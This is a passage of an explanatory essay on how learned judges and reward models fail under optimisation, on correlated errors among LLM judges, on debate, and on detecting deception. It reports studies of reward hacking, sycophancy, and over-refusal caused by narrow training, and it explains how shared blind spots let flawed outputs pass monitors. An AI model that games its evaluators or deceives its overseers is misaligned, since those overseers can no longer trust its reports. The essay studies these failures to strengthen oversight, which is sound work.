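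**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63**

Selection alone raises the violation rate from 0.1% to 63%, with no change to the judge or to the system that writes the answers.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, a version of which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains several mechanisms behind it. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes cases outside the range where the correlation held.

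For the regressional form, a formula gives the share of a gain in score that is real. Let the judge's score be the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then:

**expected true quality = judge's score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))**

If the error varies as much as the quality, half of any gain in score is real. If the error has a quarter of the quality's variance, 80% is real. The developer overestimates the winner in both cases, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so more selection always helps.

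Rare, large errors change this. The table below assumes that quality and error vary equally, then adds an error that gives 1 output in 1,000 the top score even though its quality is only average. Gains are in standard deviations of true quality.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is a violation | Average gain, normal errors only | Average gain, violations included |
|---|---|---|---|
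| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With the violations included, selection improves the answers at first and then undoes the improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result mathematically. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, then among the top-scoring cases, true quality falls as the score rises.

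### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. They studied reward models, networks that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model's score can guide best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

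Measuring true quality throughout would have taken a huge number of human labels, so Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

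The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Gao and his co-authors fitted a formula to the gold score R for each method:

- Best-of-n: **R = d(α − βd)**
- Reinforcement learning: **R = d(α − β log d)**

Here d measures how far the system's outputs have moved from those of the original system. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β how quickly that benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

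The researchers derived the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training labels also helped. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

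The gold standard was a learned model, so the curves show how small networks diverge from a larger one with a similar design, and they would not reveal an error that all of the networks shared. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, but it used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard, and those also come from a learned model.

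### Rubrics as rewards

Many developers now use an LLM judge with a rubric in place of a reward model. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt has its own rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. This lets developers use reinforcement learning for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a science version of the experiment, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5%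 to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

A more accurate training judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. During training, the researchers tracked how many of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint were rejected by all three panel members. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel members are also language models, but they matched human graders about as well as human graders usually match each other.

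Even an accurate judge can't correct an incomplete rubric. In these rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Most of the loss here came from the gap between the rubric and the target concept of a good answer, and measuring the judge's accuracy on the rubric would not reveal that gap.

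High agreement on ordinary outputs is also a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the larger model, a judge that scored immediately reached 0.88 and one that reasoned first reached 0.89. Systems trained with the judges that scored immediately eventually got top scores from them and poor scores from the larger model. Making these judges bigger only delayed the decline.

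Systems trained with the best reasoning judges also did well by the larger model's standard. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these systems, they found it had learned to get high scores from several judges, including one not used in its training, without doing what users asked. The researchers would have reported a success if they had relied on the judges' agreement.

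A real judge has many flaws that nobody has listed, so it is hard to tell which one a system is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the judge a known flaw, a bonus for some feature that the task did not call for. In six of eight settings, the system began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. It did so sooner when the feature was already common among good answers. In the worst case, the system's score on health questions fell to 36%, compared with 43% before training and 47% after the same training without the bonus.

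Human approval can also be a flawed reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules discourage it.

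### Models that write, judge and learn

The loop is tightest when related models write the training examples, judge them and learn from them. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, comes close to this. TDWI (2026) outlines its two phases:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written set of principles called a constitution, and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers.
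2. The model writes pairs of answers. Another model, trained on the constitution, picks the better one in each pair, and reinforcement learning makes answers like it more likely.

People still write the principles, choose the prompts and test the result. In the original version, human raters also compared answers for helpfulness, while a model compared them for harmlessness. This spares people from reading many harmful answers, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. But no person decides whether a particular training answer is harmful.

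A misreading shared by all the models can therefore pass through every stage. Suppose the constitution contains the pharmacy's rule "Do not give advice about doses", and the models all take "advice" to exclude anything printed on a packet. If a reply quotes the packet, the criticism stage leaves the reply unchanged, the judge does not penalise it, and the trained chatbot gives such replies consistently. A test with a related judge could then report perfect compliance. If the pharmacy meant to forbid these replies, someone there would have to read some of them to discover the misreading.

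Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that models need to understand the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic researchers have also trained models on model-written documents, including fictional stories and descriptions of Claude. This provides many more examples than people could write, but any misreading by the model that writes the documents enters the training data.

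Self-judging can still produce real improvement for a while. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a small model learned to write research plans with its own rubric-based grades as the reward, and its score from a stronger outside judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, rose from 12.0 to 21.7. When a larger model was trained the same way, its own grades kept improving, but after about 120 steps the outside judge's scores began to diverge from them. The outside judge graded the plans as increasingly less cost-effective, while the model's own grades for cost-effectiveness rose.

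### AI agents that reduced ten alignment failures

Optimising against a measurement does not always make it a worse guide to what it is meant to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on several public tests. They knew the tests' names but never saw the questions, and they did not know that there was also a held-out test.

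| Failure | Tests that the agents optimised | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval and ELEPHANT | Pushback from users over several turns |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | HarmBench and JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, with a different kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection and Tensor Trust | Agents that use software tools |
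| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI text games and InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact | Consistency of summaries |
| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies and racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens | Questions on European data protection law |
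| Reward hacking | Tasks with a visible score or an editable rubric | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Tests of calibration and of declining to answer | Science questions |

Some tests used a fixed scoring rule, such as whether the answer matched the correct one. Others used an LLM judge, and the rest graded the transcript of a whole interaction. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any test fails to improve, so a method could not succeed by doing very well on a single test.

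For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the optimised test also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, so this check relied on a model related to the agents that designed the methods.

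The variety of tests seems to have mattered a great deal. When the agents optimised for only one prompt-injection test, their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two tests they had not optimised for, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and did worse than the untrained model on the other. Three similar experiments on jailbreaks also produced almost no improvement on unseen tests. Training against a single test rewarded models for refusing harmless requests, so the researchers had to add a separate check to exclude methods that caused such refusals.

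Even with several tests, higher scores eventually stopped bringing much further benefit. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is worst, a method with one of the lowest test scores got 8.1, one with a middling score got 5.4, and the top scorer got 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues note that there may be nothing more to learn from the tests, that small models may be unable to improve further, or that returns may just be diminishing slowly. The methods may also have had a drawback, since scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops were small enough to pass the researchers' check for a loss of ability.

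Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates the agents' result, as in regressional Goodhart.

In another experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri as the target. The agent created about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was no longer a held-out measure, so the result is weaker evidence that behaviour improved outside the audit. People still chose the ten failures and decided which side effects would disqualify a method.

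The evidence covers failures that researchers can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, and that people and agents may overlook the same errors in it. A series of good results could then make people wrongly confident that a system is safe.

### What slows the divergence

**Early stopping** ends training before the true score falls. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original system had much the same effect. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They give the system the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are for the same system without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure and the panel's score peaked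 within 100 training steps of each other. The signal wouldn't have revealed that the rubrics were incomplete, though. With the stronger judge, both the signal and the panel's rubric score were still improving near the end of training, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when it graded without the rubric.

**Refreshed labels** come from people judging the system's new outputs, so that developers can retrain the reward model before continuing. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, the formula of Gao and his co-authors becomes:

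**R = d(α − β log d + β log k)**

Four rounds would leave the gold score almost four times as high as the single-round peak, at the distance where a single round would have brought it back to its starting level. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The researchers didn't test it, and they expect it to fail if the rounds are too short. Refreshing the labels also doesn't reduce the regressional errors that α reflects.

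**Changing the rubric during training** reduces how much a model can gain by exploiting any single flaw. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. Late in training, leaving out 50% raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 28% to 30% on the medical questions and from 50% to 57% on the science ones. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

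**Held-out evaluators** are judges, tests or people whose verdicts play no part in training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), gains from rubric training persisted with judges from other model families but were only about one percentage point. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) added a blinded comparison in which people judged 30 pairs of research reports, a small sample that its researchers treat only as a check on the direction of the result. Human readers are especially valuable because a held-out language model can make the same mistake as the training judge, as Liu and colleagues found. An evaluator also stops being fully held out once developers use it to choose between versions. Chen and his co-authors used their held-out tests to choose some methods, so they relied on Petri for the final check.

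**Conservative scoring** lowers the reward when the evaluator is uncertain. For example, if the reward is the score minus the uncertainty, an answer that scores 9 with an uncertainty of 4 gets 5, and one that scores 7 with an uncertainty of 1 gets 6. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites evidence that such adjustments can reduce overoptimisation, as can combining several reward models. They help only if the evaluator tends to be uncertain where it is wrong, because an answer it confidently overrates keeps its full reward.

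**Rewards that a program can check** remove the learned judge from part of the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that agents which improve themselves need such checks. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) used a fixed rule to correct the judge's wrongly high scores in a job-search system. When the system was trained by reinforcement learning without the rule, an independent judge scored it 0.036 points below one trained only on examples, barely more than the 0.03 margin of error.

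In the pharmacy, a program could confirm that every dose in the chatbot's reply appears on the packet. Training against this check could not teach the chatbot to invent doses, but it could teach it never to mention one, because replies without doses would also get the highest score.

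## Does checking one learned judge with another help?

When no program can check an output, developers often add another learned judge to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each of two judges misses 2% of violations, and software blocks any output that either judge flags. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a violation is 2% × 2% = 0.04%, so one violation in 2,500 gets through instead of one in 50.

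The benefit is much smaller if both judges find the same violations hard. Write p for the share of violations that each judge misses and ρ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always miss the same cases. Then:

**chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

With ρ = 0.3, the two judges jointly miss 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.63%, of violations, 16 times the figure for independent judges. The added judge misses only 2% of all violations but 31% of those the other judge misses. When p is small, the share of one judge's misses that the other also misses is close to ρ, so improving both judges hardly changes it. For example, two judges that each miss 0.2% of violations, with the same correlation, jointly miss 0.06%, about 30% of what either misses alone. The added judge also raises false alarms of its own. If each judge wrongly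 flags 1% of compliant outputs, the pair can wrongly flag up to 2%.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

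Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold" program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

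The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry rather than to the specification. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

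Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from five systems, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed on the same test in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. In two of the 15 launch conditions, many agents made the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

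Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 of the million tests, and the average group of three failed 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures by individual programs. Without it, the average program failed 173 tests, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

Two judges can miss the same violations even if neither influences the other. Suppose 10% of violations are hard, and each judge independently misses a random fifth of those and none of the rest. Each judge then misses 2% of all violations, but both miss 10% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%, ten times the 0.04% expected if their errors were independent. Training two judges separately therefore doesn't make their errors independent unless different cases are hard for each.

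Testing can expose a large correlation with fairly few labelled violations. Out of 1,000, two judges that each miss 2% with a correlation of 0.3 would miss about six of the same violations, while independent judges would usually have no misses in common. It is much harder to show that joint misses are as rare as independence predicts, which here is 0.04%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, testers need about 7,500 labelled violations without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software.

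### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 exam questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

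Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. If the trend continues, stronger judges will make fewer errors, but another strong judge will catch a smaller share of them.

Recent measurements show that leading models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

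Wrong labels could explain part of this correlation. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and two judges make real errors independently on 5% of the pairs. Both will seem wrong on most of the mislabelled pairs, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.33. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among their weaker judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges are wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels affect their correlation much less than they would for judges that are wrong on 8%.

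### Judging related models

A judge can also make the same errors as the system it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. In an example from Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across nine judges, the more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

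Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones, or may be choosing almost at random when it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these effects by replacing a judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 39%, only 7 points more than it gave another model's. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 23 points. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

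Having a different model from the same family judge a model's answers doesn't remove the problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers, and no model judged its own. They compared the support each family's answers received from a judge in that family with the support they received from the other judges, which cancels out differences in quality. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges also found text from their own family more predictable, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

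Other evidence also suggests that judges respond to familiar text more than to the author's identity. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. Authorship labels, true or false, still changed the scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for models from the judge's own family when it used human scores as the baseline.

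The effect therefore varies, but a few points can decide a close comparison between two systems. Using a judge from another model family is an easy precaution, but the results for GPT, Claude and Grok show that it doesn't make the judge's errors independent.

### What panels of judges gained

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges classified whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

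Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this is:

**k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 count as 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, an unlimited number would count as only about 2.6. These figures describe how precisely a panel measures an average, so two judges wouldn't necessarily be as accurate as the panel of nine. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

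All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so no method of counting their votes can correct those errors. Some of these answers may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Even when the judges were unanimous, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time.

Panels can still improve on a typical member by outvoting mistakes that most other members don't share. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved results on their consistency test by up to 15%, though that test does not measure accuracy. But developers can overestimate how much evidence a panel's votes provide. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

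### What makes another check informative

A low error correlation isn't enough to make a second judge useful, since a judge that guesses at random also makes errors unrelated to anyone else's. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong on about 34% of pairs. The table below uses these averages to estimate what happens when another judge checks a leading model that is wrong on 80 of 1,000 pairs and a person reviews every disagreement.

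| Added judge | Disagreements to review | Errors found, of 80 | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 65 | 32 | 2 |
| A small open model | 348 | 44 | 8 |

The small model exposes more errors, but the person has to read five times as many pairs. Neither judge exposes much more than half of the errors. Which one is better depends on how serious the errors are and how much work each review takes.

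Adding a second judge that differs only superficially from the first helps little. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors on RewardBench as judges with the same style. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Different training data can help more if it covers cases the original data lacks, which is the reason for training a specification network separately from the system it checks.

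A second judge that uses different evidence has difficulty with different cases. Dark clothing can hide a pedestrian from a camera at night, but radar, which measures reflected radio waves, may still detect her. The benefit disappears if both signals pass through one faulty component, as the sensor data did in the Tempe crash.

Judges that read text have a similar problem. If an AI agent reports, "I ran the tests and they all passed," two judges that read only this message can both accept it even if it is false. A short program could instead search the log of the agent's commands for the test run and its result. The log is useful only if the agent can't alter it. The judges that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues tested all read the same text, so those results don't show how much different evidence would help.

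**A different question** may be easier to answer. The pharmacy's judge has to decide whether a reply gives "advice about doses". A program can check whether the reply contains a number followed by "mg" or "tablets". It would flag some harmless replies and miss doses written in words, but it would catch "take 2 tablets" however persuasively the rest of the reply was worded.

### Debate as a way to divide a hard question

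Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to replace a hard question with an easier one. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Ideally, one debater will point out a flaw in the other's argument that the judge can check but would not have found.

For example, two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one.

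1. Each debater states a total for the first 512 invoices and another for the last 512. The judge checks that these add up to the debater's overall total.
2. Because the overall totals differ, the debaters must disagree about at least one half. They choose such a half and split it again.
3. After ten splits, they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge reads it.

If one debater is honest and the other gave a false total, then each time a false figure is split into parts, at least one part must also be false. The honest debater can follow the false figures down to a single invoice. The judge does some addition and reads one invoice instead of 1,024.

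*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a theorem that extends this idea. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only a modest amount of computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. But real debaters don't play optimally. An argument may contain an error that neither debater can locate, and the judge may get the final step wrong.

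### What the debate experiments found

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For example, the task might be to find the largest number in a list, and the proposed program might start with zero and replace it whenever it finds a larger number. A critic could suggest trying the list −3, −5. The program returns 0, which isn't in the list, so the judge can confirm the fault by working through one short example.

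The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. They used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so further argument used more compute without measurably improving accuracy.

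In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used obscure scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, human judges chose the right statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Among judges who heard from a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant. But the two groups ended only 9 points apart and, judging by the percentages, each probably had fewer than 100 people, so chance could explain that difference.

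The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Groups of people reached 65.3% accuracy with weighted votes, but no method of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, so more discussion between similar judges can spread an error.

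Earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues help explain the differences. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, because they could quote the relevant passage. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

Using debate in training puts the judge under optimisation pressure again. According to the same review, Wells and colleagues (2026) improved a model's mathematical reasoning by training it with debate and a weaker judge, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking with debate than with standard training on AI feedback.

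Prover-verifier training instead tries to make answers easier to check. A large model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a small model, the verifier, can evaluate. According to Elasky and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used this training to make models' reasoning easier to follow, but it optimises for readable reasoning, not for true conclusions. The verifier also has to learn from solutions marked right or wrong. Those marks are available for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but usually not for a request for medical advice.

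### Where a chain of checks ends

If we add a second judge to check the first, we still have to ask what checks the second. Some chains of checks end in a mechanical test or a measurement, while others end in an unchecked verdict.

| Chain of checks | Where it ends | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A critic names an input, and a computer runs the program on it | The program's output | Whether the expected output is what the user wanted |
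| A judge questions an agent's report, and software compares it with the log | An entry in the log | Whether the log is complete and unaltered |
| A perception system estimates a distance, and testers measure it | An instrument reading | Whether the test resembles the road |
| A judge rates outputs, and people label a random sample | Human verdicts | Whether people recognise the violations |
| Debaters argue about a rule, and a model decides | A learned verdict | Whether the model interprets the rule as intended |
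| A stronger judge checks a panel | A learned verdict | Which errors all the models share |

Even mechanical checks depend on earlier choices. The "gold" program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had passed several million tests, but the researchers acknowledged that a fault common to all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed. Language models wrote the test cases for Elasky and colleagues' programming problems. A computer can run such tests without judgment, but someone still has to decide whether they represent the task.

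Debate can't always reduce a dispute to a question that can be checked mechanically. Two debaters may agree on the wording of the pharmacy's rule and of a reply that quotes a packet, yet disagree about whether the reply counts as advice. Splitting the dispute into smaller steps doesn't settle that question, so a judge still has to answer it.

However, people don't have to check each step in a chain of judges separately. Statistically, a panel, a debate and a final judge together are one learned evaluator, g. People can audit g with a random sample, using the same number of labels as for a single judge, without knowing how the judges' errors are correlated.

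This works only where people can produce reliable labels. Debate is meant for questions too hard for that, so researchers test it on easier questions with known answers, or use a judge with less information or ability than the debaters. Applying the results to questions nobody can check requires assuming that honest arguments remain easier to defend than false ones. A second learned judge can't establish this if it accepts the same false arguments as the first, though philosophers disagree about whether agreement between fallible sources is enough to justify a belief.

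## How would anyone know that a deception detector works?

For some questions, people can't produce the labels needed to check a learned evaluator, and deception is a clear example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model that misremembers a date doesn't meet this definition, and neither does one that writes a liar's lines for a novel. The label therefore depends on the model's aims and beliefs, which a transcript doesn't show directly.

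People infer the beliefs and aims of animals and each other all the time. Smith and colleagues explain that beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often guess the third. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl, it probably doesn't know that there is food inside. But nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so an observer who sees its actions still has to work out both its beliefs and its desires. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its words. Fingerprints at the scene can show that a thief wasn't at home as he claimed, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement expresses its belief.

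### A definition that works for small games

Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023) formally defined deception in terms of behaviour alone. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game. A signaller, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. The target, T, sees S's action and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

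Suppose T attacks whenever S retreats. A weak S would get 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so S always defends. Because S is usually strong, T does best to leave a defending S alone. When S is weak, it deceives T about being strong, because three conditions hold:

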